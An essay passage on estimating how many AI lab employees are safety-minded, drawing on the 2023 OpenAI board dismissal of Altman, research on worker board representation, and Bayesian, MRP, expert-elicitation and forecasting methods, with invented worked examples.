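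| Helen Toner | Strategy director at a security think tank | Yes | No |

On 17 November Sutskever told Altman over a video call that he was fired, and the board announced it minutes later. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. The only reason they gave in their statement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board.

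Senior employees had supplied much of the case against Altman. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo to the outside directors came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In May 2024 Toner said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman to the board and backed this up with documents. She also gave her own reasons, saying that Altman had not told the directors beforehand that ChatGPT was coming out, had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

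These complaints came from a few people at the top and concerned Altman's conduct, so they don't show what other staff thought of him or of AI.

The board made Murati interim chief executive. Within two days she was pressing for Altman's return, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch. They also approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who turned down talks that could have led to a merger. On 20 November nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter calling on the board to resign. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November.

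The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who stayed on. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* says that two of the three directors who fired Altman resigned, but this count seems to leave out Sutskever, who also lost his seat. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, who had respectively led a charitable foundation, Sony's legal department and the grocery-delivery company Instacart. No AI safety researcher joined until Kolter did that August.

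### What the dispute was about

The staff's letter mainly attacked the way the directors had handled the dismissal, so it doesn't show that the staff were taking sides on safety. A popular reading is that a cautious board lost to a commercially minded staff, but the evidence for it is about the board. Toner had co-written a paper, published weeks before the dismissal, that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's restraint. When executives warned her that the company might collapse, she reportedly replied that this could be consistent with its mission. The board's approach to Anthropic is also consistent with a cautious board.

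Others think the dispute was about honesty. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff the next day that the decision had nothing to do with safety practices, and Shear wrote that no specific disagreement on safety had caused it. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. None of them was neutral. The chief operating officer and Shear needed to calm the company, and OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings.

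Honesty and safety are also hard to separate here. In 2025 Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told the board a safety panel had approved three disputed features of GPT-4, and that Toner found it had approved only one. Someone with no particular fear of AI could object to that, but someone very afraid of it would object more strongly, because a board can't oversee safety if the chief executive misleads it.

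The third explanation is that staff were protecting their company and their shares. Altman's dismissal had endangered a share sale, which went ahead after he returned. Staff may also have signed because they liked their colleagues and didn't want a successful company to fall apart over a dispute that nobody had explained to them. A researcher worried about safety might even have signed for that reason, since otherwise most of OpenAI would probably have moved to Microsoft, out of the nonprofit board's reach.

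The record fits a dispute that began over trust, partly trust about safety, and that the staff then treated as a question of whether OpenAI would survive. If so, the dispute reveals very little about how many of the staff were safety-minded. Sutskever, for example, was helping to lead OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI when he voted to remove Altman, but three days later he signed the letter demanding that his own board resign. An outsider who inferred his views from the side he took would classify him as safety-minded after the vote and commercially minded after the letter.

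### Why six seats can't represent a company

Suppose, generously, that a lab filled its six board seats by drawing names at random from the staff list, and three of the six turned out to be safety-minded. The best guess for the whole staff would be 50%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 88%. If the true share were 12%, about one draw in 40 would still include three or more safety-minded people. If it were 88%, three or fewer would turn up about as often. If all six board members were safety-minded, the interval would still run from 54% to 100%. Estimating the staff share to within ten points either way would require a board of about 100.

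Real boards aren't random samples of their staff. In early November 2023 an outsider might have classed three of the six directors, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, as safety-minded (a guess in each case). After the new board took over, the same outsider might have classed none of its three members that way. The estimate for the staff would have dropped from 50% to zero in under a week, even though the staff of 770 had barely changed.

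People who appoint directors usually look for something the staff lack. Lichtenberg names the four people on Anthropic's trust in October 2026, when its fifth seat was empty: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. According to The Standard, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former official in Donald Trump's White House. All of them may take AI risk very seriously, but you couldn't guess from their careers that Anthropic had the highest signing rate of any lab on "Pacing the Frontier".

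Directors also have duties that employees don't. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission and no obligation to make money for investors. An engineer who shared all of Toner's beliefs but had a mortgage and unsold shares could reasonably have wanted a different outcome.

A board's composition can still be weak evidence about the staff if the same people shape both. Founders who fear AI may hire cautious engineers and also pick cautious directors. Suppose a cautious majority on the board is 60% likely at a lab where 40% of staff are safety-minded, and 40% likely at a lab where only 10% are. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so seeing such a majority would move someone from even odds between the two kinds of lab to 60% on the first. If the founders choose directors for their knowledge of audits and chip contracts, the ratio is 1 and the estimate shouldn't move.

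An estimate that weights people's views by their influence should include directors, because they can dismiss the chief executive. Each director counts as one powerful person and does not represent anyone else.

### Companies where workers elect directors

In several European countries, the law lets employees elect some board members. German companies have two boards, a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. At companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board. At larger companies they elect half, but the shareholders' side can choose the chairman, who has a second vote to break ties. Germans call this system *Mitbestimmung*, or co-determination.

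Comparing companies that have worker directors with companies that don't is misleading, because they differ in size, age and industry. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, instead compares German stock corporations founded shortly before and shortly after a reform in August 1994. Until then, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the board seats. The reform exempted new ones with fewer than 500 employees, but most existing ones of that size still had to follow the rule. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so a lasting difference between them probably came from the worker directors. As a check, the economists made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

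They found no effect on wages, on the gap between high and low earners, or on the share of income that went to workers. If anything, the companies with worker directors invested more, although economists had long worried that such directors would discourage investment by claiming its proceeds as higher pay.

Studies from the Nordic countries had similar results. In Norway, Christine Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that people earned more, and had steadier earnings, at companies with workers on the board. Nearly all of the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for company size and union membership. In *Voice at Work*, Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers a right to representation at companies with at least 150 employees. Voluntary departures didn't change, although Hirschman's theory of exit and voice predicts that people who gain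 a voice will resign less often. Interviews suggested that the representatives mostly helped information flow between managers and staff.

Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed this literature in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and concluded that the effects on workers and companies were either zero or small and positive. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little real authority, since workers can't win a vote with a third of the seats, or even with half if the chairman opposes them and has a casting vote. Another is that workers in these countries already had plenty of informal influence, in which case the results might not apply in California.

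Worker directors matter where the rules give them a veto. At Volkswagen, workers hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which must approve building or moving a factory by a two-thirds majority. The studies measure pay, investment and departures, and none covers a decision like delaying a dangerous product. An engineer on a lab's board might change few votes on salaries but still cause a lot of trouble by asking, in front of the other directors, to see the results of a failed safety test.

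According to this research, even companies whose workers choose directors act much as they would without those directors. An outsider who sees one of these companies' boards approve a risky launch therefore learns very little about whether employees wanted it.

An outsider could learn far more about staff views from the election than from the resulting board. If a candidate for an employee seat promised to argue for "stop together", an outsider could treat votes for her much like yes votes in a secret ballot on that question. The match would be imperfect, since some people would vote for her for other reasons, such as her promise of better parental leave.

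### Directors' politics and employees' politics

Political donations offer another way to check whether a company's leaders resemble its staff. Alma Cohen and colleagues, in *The Politics of CEOs* (2019), traced the donations of chief executives at 1,500 large American companies between 2000 and 2017. More than half gave mainly to Republicans and about a fifth mainly to Democrats. Staff at AI labs give overwhelmingly to Democrats, so if the labs' chief executives gave like those in the study, few would match their workforce.

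Employees do respond to their bosses' politics, though. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (2020), by Ilona Babenko, Viktar Fedaseyeu and Song Zhang, found that employees gave almost three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to candidates he or she didn't. The pattern also held around changes of chief executive, including those that followed a death or retirement, so it didn't arise only because like-minded people chose to work together. When leaders and staff donate to the same candidates, some of the match may therefore come from imitation or pressure, which makes it poor evidence that they reached the same view independently.

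Leaders and staff who support the same party can still disagree about regulation. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology founders and executives for a 2019 paper. Most were Democrats and favoured higher taxes on the rich, but they were much more hostile to regulating business than other Democrats were. Even if a lab's board and staff are both Democratic, an outsider can't assume they agree on whether the state should be able to stop a training run.

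Directors' beliefs seem to affect what boards decide. In *The Elephant (or Donkey) in the Boardroom* (2017), Abhinav Gupta and Adam Wowak measured the politics of directors at large American companies, using a sample of more than 4,000 chief executives. Conservative boards paid chief executives more than liberal boards did, and tied their pay more closely to the company's results. The study can't fully rule out that conservative boards sit at companies that would have paid more anyway, but the pattern is consistent with directors acting on their convictions.

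### What a change of directors can indicate

A new director is useful evidence about owners' priorities and upcoming decisions. In January 2025 OpenAI appointed Adebayo Ogunlesi, who runs an infrastructure investment firm. A week later it announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. An outsider could have inferred from the appointment that OpenAI expected to spend heavily on construction, although the appointment didn't cause the plan, which must have been in preparation for months.

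The special share that Anthropic added between drafts of its prospectus is informative in the same way. The founders evidently didn't want to leave ordinary shareholder votes to the public. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that some decisions may hurt the share price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Founders would write that whether they wanted to protect a costly safety policy or simply to stay in charge. Either way, the share reflects the views of only seven people out of a staff of about 5,300.

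To connect a board to staff opinion, an outsider needs evidence that the staff's views reached the board. A rule that the trustees must consult employees before appointing a director would help if the results became public. Board minutes that recorded the answers to a staff survey would also help. If a departing director said that staff had asked her to oppose a launch, her account would be useful mainly for how many had asked and which teams they came from.

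Anthropic's Class E shares might one day provide a real count of staff views. A listed American company must publish the results of shareholder votes, so if Class E holders ever voted on a proposal as a separate group, the totals should become public. If the proposal were to weaken the trust, for example, the totals would show how employees had voted on a safety issue.

Published totals would still count votes rather than people. Suppose ten early employees have pledged 500,000 shares each to charity, 1,000 later employees have pledged 1,000 each, and each pledged share carries one vote. The ten then hold 5 million of the 6 million votes. If they all voted in favour and everyone else voted against, the published result would be 83% in favour, even though 99% of the voters were against.

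## Combining the evidence into an estimate with a range

No single kind of evidence is enough to establish what share of a lab's staff are safety-minded, but an outsider can combine several kinds using Bayes' rule. The outsider assigns a starting probability to each possible share, then adjusts it for each piece of evidence. Choosing the numbers is much harder than doing the arithmetic, which takes a few minutes.

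### The procedure

1. Write down the question, the group and the date, such as "What share of all staff would have said yes to 'stop together' on 1 December 2026?"
2. Choose a few possible shares and give each a starting probability, called a *prior*. Evidence used here can't be used again later. Someone who starts low because Leo Gao thought most OpenAI staff had no strong beliefs shouldn't then list his comment as new evidence.
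3. List every piece of evidence, including any that seems to point the wrong way, and note whether it probably overstates or understates the share.
4. Judge how probable each piece of evidence would be if each possible share were the true one. These probabilities are called *likelihoods*.
5. Look for evidence that comes from the same people or events, and reduce its combined weight.
6. Multiply each prior by its likelihoods, then divide each result by the total so that they add up to 100%. These are the *posterior* probabilities.
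7. Report a range and say what would change it.

In symbols, the posterior probability of a possible share *H* after seeing evidence *E* is:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*)

Here P(*E*) is the total from step 6. If a share has a prior of zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, so the list should include any share that a sensible critic might believe. If a survey's nonresponse bounds rule out a share, the outsider can drop it.

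### An invented example

An outsider wants to know how many of a lab's 4,000 staff would say yes to "stop together". She considers shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, and gives each a prior of one third. She has three pieces of evidence.

The first is a mildly worded letter that 12% of staff signed, along with the chief executive. She guesses that 30% of safety-minded staff would sign such a letter, and 4% of the others. The signing-rate formula predicts that about 7% of all staff would sign if the safety-minded share were 10%, 12% if it were 30%, and 20% if it were 60%. The actual rate fits a 30% share best, but her guesses could easily be wrong, so she doesn't make the other two likelihoods very low.

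Four people also resigned publicly over safety that year. She thinks this is slightly more likely if 30% of the staff are safety-minded than if the share is at either extreme, because a small safety-minded group has few people who could resign, and a large one may expect to win arguments without leaving.

Finally, a newspaper quoted two dozen worried employees. She enters a likelihood of 1 for each of the three shares, because a reporter could have found that many worried employees at any of them. Any other number would do if it were the same for all three.

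| | Share is 10% | Share is 30% | Share is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Letter | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Departures | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Press report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Likelihoods multiplied | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Posterior | 17% | 57% | 26% |

The press report hasn't changed her estimate. The other evidence has made 30% the most probable share, but the probability-weighted average of the three shares has only moved from 33% to 34%, so reporting the average alone would hide what she has learned. She can't exclude either extreme, so her range is still 10% to 60%.

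Better evidence would narrow the range quickly. If 50 randomly chosen employees answered honestly and 15 said yes, that result would be about 2,000 times as probable with a true share of 30% as with 10%, and about 10,000 times as probable as with 60%.

### Changing the assumptions

Suppose two of the four people who left had organised the letter and resigned when management ignored it. The letter and the departures are then partly the same evidence. Strictly, the outsider should ask how probable the departures were given both the safety-minded share and the existence of the letter. That is hard to judge, so the outsider can instead roughly correct for the overlap by raising the departures' likelihoods to a power between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which counts them fully. A power of 0.5 turns 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 into about 0.55, 0.63 and 0.55.

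The table shows the results of this change and of two different priors. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Version | 10% | 30% | 60% | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 57% | 26% | 34% |
| Departures at half weight | 19% | 54% | 28% | 35% |
| Departures ignored | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Priors of 70%, 20% and 10% | 46% | 44% | 10% | 24% |
| Priors of 10%, 20% and 70% | 6% | 37% | 58% | 46% |

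The overlap makes little difference because the departures were already weak evidence. The prior matters much more. Before seeing any evidence, the people in the last two rows would have had average estimates of 19% and 49%. The evidence narrows the gap between them from 30 points to 22.

Overlap is a serious problem when many pieces of evidence share a cause. Suppose one incident leads to a letter, a resignation, some angry posts, a few donations and a magazine article, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Treating them as independent multiplies the odds by 32 and raises a 50% belief to 97%. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the belief should rise only to 67%. Jacob Coxon signed a letter, resigned, appeared in press coverage and testified in New York, so a careless outsider could count him four times.

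### Reweighting by role and seniority

A survey of the lab's staff would usually be the best evidence. Weighting its answers by department helps, but also weighting by seniority or location creates many small groups, some with almost no respondents.

Political scientists have a similar problem when they estimate opinion in each American state from a national poll. Their standard approach, according to *Bounding MrP* (2026), is *multilevel regression with post-stratification*, or MRP. A statistical model first predicts how people in each group would answer. The researcher then averages the predictions, weighting each group by its size:

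*θ* = Σ *π*꜀ × *y*꜀

Here *y*꜀ is the predicted share of yeses in group *c*, *π*꜀ is that group's share of the population and *θ* is the estimate for everyone. For small groups, the model uses *partial pooling*, which pulls their results towards those of similar groups. Ordinary reweighting works poorly when some groups are empty, as *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) points out, and researchers usually have to merge those groups with others or ignore how traits combine.

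In this invented survey of 4,000 staff, a simple rule stands in for the model. The rule adds 16 imaginary replies to each group, with the same share of yes replies as the group's whole department.

| Group | Staff | Replies | Yes | Raw share | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior research | 600 | 90 | 60 | 67% | 67% |
| Senior research | 400 | 50 | 38 | 76% | 75% |
| Junior, other departments | 2,400 | 56 | 12 | 21% | 22% |
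| Senior, other departments | 600 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 35% |

Of the 200 people who replied, 56.5% said yes. Weighting each group's raw share by its headcount reduces that to 42%, but four of the respondents then represent 600 people. With pooling, the estimate falls to 36%. The amount of pooling was set by an arbitrary number, 16, whereas a real model would base it on the differences between groups.

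MRP can work well with very unrepresentative samples. Before the 2012 US presidential election, researchers used it to adjust a survey of Xbox players. The adjusted results were close to those of telephone polls and showed the same sharp fall in Barack Obama's support after his first debate, according to *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014).

The method requires the number of people in each group, which labs don't publish. An outsider could estimate these numbers from professional profiles. In the example, an outsider who knew only that the lab had 1,000 researchers and 1,000 senior staff, but not how many people were both, could still put the estimate between 35% and 37%.

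It matters more whether the chosen traits predict people's views, a condition that *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) also stresses. *Know your population and know your model* (2019) says that pollsters often use party identification, although they have to estimate its distribution from other surveys because the census doesn't record it. At a lab, the nearest equivalent may be whether someone signed "Pacing the Frontier", because the total number of signers is public. A couple of hundred replies spread across departments would be a sensible minimum, and more traits would require more replies.

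MRP gives false precision when the people who reply differ from others in the same group. It assumes that each group's respondents are effectively a random sample of that group, as *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020) explains for a poll in Belarus. If people who would stop were twice as likely as others to reply in every group of the invented lab, the true share would be 24% instead of 36%, but the software would still report a narrow margin of error. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) says such margins have no clear statistical meaning in the Xbox survey, whose participants also chose to take part.

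A bigger sample doesn't correct this. In 1936 the magazine Literary Digest received nearly 2.5 million responses and still failed to predict Franklin Roosevelt's re-election, while George Gallup predicted it with a small representative sample, as the review *Forecasting* (2020) recounts.

### Asking experts systematically

Structured expert elicitation collects judgements from several people under fixed rules. An outsider could use it to set the priors or likelihoods by asking former employees, recruiters and reporters who cover the lab. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes three versions. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator leads a discussion in which participants may place chips in boxes to show how probable they think each value is. The Delphi method collects estimates over several rounds, with anonymous feedback between rounds. Cooke's method gives more weight to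 experts who do well on test questions.

People who fear their employer will probably prefer to answer privately. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) shows one way to collect private estimates. Each expert confidentially gave a facilitator their lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimates of each price change. The facilitator used Cooke's method to weight the experts' estimates based on their answers to test questions about past food prices.

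Cooke's method weights each expert by the product of two scores. *Calibration* measures whether the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should. *Informativeness* is higher when the ranges are narrower, since someone who always answers "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong but tells us nothing. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose experts give 90% ranges for ten facts about AI labs, such as the share of Anthropic's July signers who chose anonymity. One expert's ranges contain nine of the answers and another's contain four. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts, so the second expert should get almost no weight. With only three questions, however, a well-calibrated expert would have a 27% chance of missing at least one. More test questions give better estimates of experts' scores, according to *A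 Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). Five to ten experts and at least ten questions would be a reasonable target. Without good questions, it is safer to weight everyone equally.

The case for performance weights is weaker than it may look. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that some early comparisons scored the competing methods with Cooke's own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights, which may have favoured his method. Test questions can also be related. If all ten concern OpenAI, one surprise there could make every answer wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for such dependence.

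For labs, the main danger is that someone who knows the headcounts and share prices may be poor at judging what colleagues think. This is hard to test, because few questions about opinion have known answers.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

A reasonable objection is that nobody knows whether the chance of a letter is 0.2 or 0.4, and that putting guesses through a formula only makes them look scientific. The posterior of 57% in the example depends entirely on numbers that the outsider made up, and people who quote it will probably leave that out. Established survey methods also involve personal choices, such as which traits to use for weighting, but pollsters can compare their results with elections.

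The numbers are still useful because they let two analysts see exactly where they disagree. Suppose a second analyst thinks staff signed the letter mainly because the chief executive did, so she gives the letter a likelihood of 0.4 at every share. She gets 30%, 40% and 30%, compared with the first analyst's 17%, 57% and 26%. They disagree only about the letter, so they can look for evidence on why people signed it.

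The reaction to "Pacing the Frontier" shows why giving numbers would help. thezvi wrote that the letter noticeably increased his hope, and took it as unmistakable evidence that many lab employees were "terrified" of what might happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed how much the signers disagreed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, for example, didn't know what form the tools for pacing AI should take and hoped that any governance wouldn't become excessive. Neither writer gave a number, so a reader can't tell how much they disagree. If both estimated how likely the letter would be to get 1,200 signatures at companies where few people were frightened, the disagreement would be much clearer.

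This defence justifies writing the numbers down, but it doesn't make them accurate. To check their accuracy, the outsider has to predict something and see whether it happens.

### Testing an estimate by prediction

The next staff letter offers a good test. Before it appears, the outsider can publish a probability for each range of signing rates at each lab. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how well the forecast did:

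*B* = Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *f*ᵢ is the probability given to outcome *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

Suppose the outsider gives a 10% chance to a signing rate below 5%, 25% to a rate between 5% and 10%, 40% to one between 10% and 15%, and 25% to anything higher. If 13% of staff sign, the score is 0.1² + 0.25² + (0.4 − 1)² + 0.25², or about 0.50. Someone who expected a similar rate to last time might have put 70% on the correct range and 10% on each of the others, for a better score of 0.12. If an elaborate estimate can't beat this simple forecast, there is no evidence that the extra work adds anything.

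The forecast has to specify when the signatures are counted. "Pacing the Frontier" grew from 1,134 signatures on launch day to 1,324 by the time the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it. Even on launch day, two counts of Anthropic's signatures differed by 13. The forecast should also specify each lab's headcount.

#### Forecasts around the real letters

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of staff signatures before the letters of November 2023 or July 2026. Organisers usually keep letters secret until launch, so a very accurate forecast might come from someone who had already seen the text, and its accuracy wouldn't show that an estimator is reliable.

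A prediction market on whether Sam Altman would keep his job opened in September 2023 and held steady until the day OpenAI's board dismissed him, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), so traders evidently didn't expect the dismissal. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reports that the probability of his return on Polymarket then rose from 10% to 55% within a day as news of the staff revolt spread. Altman did return, so the 10% forecast would have had a Brier score of 1.62 and the 55% forecast a score of 0.41, where lower is better. These outcomes depended on the board and investors as well as the staff.

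Traders on the forecasting site Manifold correctly favoured a total between 30,000 and 99,999 signatures on the 2025 question *How many total signatures will the "Statement on Superintelligence" have*. But that petition was open to the public, so the total is weak evidence about lab employees.

Another Manifold question, *How many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505*, comes closest to testing a claim about lab staff. Its creator suspected that OpenAI would treat quick signing of the November 2023 letter as a test of loyalty, and that slower signers would be more likely to leave. Traders predicted how many of the 265 employees missing from the first leaked list would still work there a year later. Their final odds were 52% that at least 80% would stay, 28% that between 60% and 80% would, 15% for the next range down, and 2% for each of the lowest two.

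The question's creator later posted a count on Manifold, which found that 81% had stayed. Because some information was missing, the true figure could be anywhere from 69% to 84%, a range that covers two of the five possible answers. The traders' score is 0.33 if at least 80% stayed and 0.81 if fewer did, which is slightly worse than the 0.80 they would have got by giving all five answers the same probability.

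Outside the two teams most concerned about catastrophic risk from AI, people who signed after the first leak were about as likely to stay as other staff, at around 90%. Only about half the members of those two teams stayed. This result contradicted the creator's own idea, and it would have given an outsider reason to stop treating slow signing in itself as a sign of future departures.

An estimate of the share of safety-minded staff can predict signatures well and still be wrong, because labs with very different shares can have the same signing rate. To tell such labs apart, the outsider should predict several kinds of result, including how many staff sign a letter that management opposes or how they vote in an internal ballot.

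### A one-page template

This version describes the invented lab from the first example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the company stop for six months if a binding agreement made its main rivals stop too? |
| Group and date | All 4,000 staff on 1 December 2026; headcount from a company filing |
| Starting probabilities | One third each for shares of 10%, 30% and 60%; no strong reason to favour any |
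| Letter | 12% signed; may overstate the share because the chief executive signed; likelihoods 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Departures | Four over safety; direction of bias unclear; likelihoods 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Press report | Two dozen worried sources; overstates the share if taken as typical; likelihoods 1, 1, 1 |
| Shared sources | Two leavers organised the letter; halving the weight of departures lowers the probability of a 30% share from 57% to 54% |
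| Result | About 30% is most probable; range 10% to 60% |
| Effect of other priors | Average share between 24% and 46% |
| What would change it | Honest answers from 50 random staff, or a letter that the chief executive opposed |
| Prediction | 40% chance that between 10% and 15% of staff sign the next similar letter within a week |
| Not estimated | The commercially minded share |
| Author's interests | Who paid for the work, and the author's own view on stopping |

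### Signs of a careless estimate

- It gives one exact percentage, perhaps with a decimal point, and no range.
- It says "staff" when the evidence covers only researchers, or doesn't give a date.
- It subtracts the safety-minded share from 100% and calls everyone else commercially minded.
- It treats a letter as proof that staff are worried, and would have treated the absence of a letter as proof that they were too frightened to sign one.
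- It lists many articles without checking whether they rely on the same sources.
- It reports a survey's margin of error but leaves out how many people didn't answer.
- The author chose the likelihoods after seeing which answer they would produce.
- Nothing that could happen in the next year would show that it was wrong.
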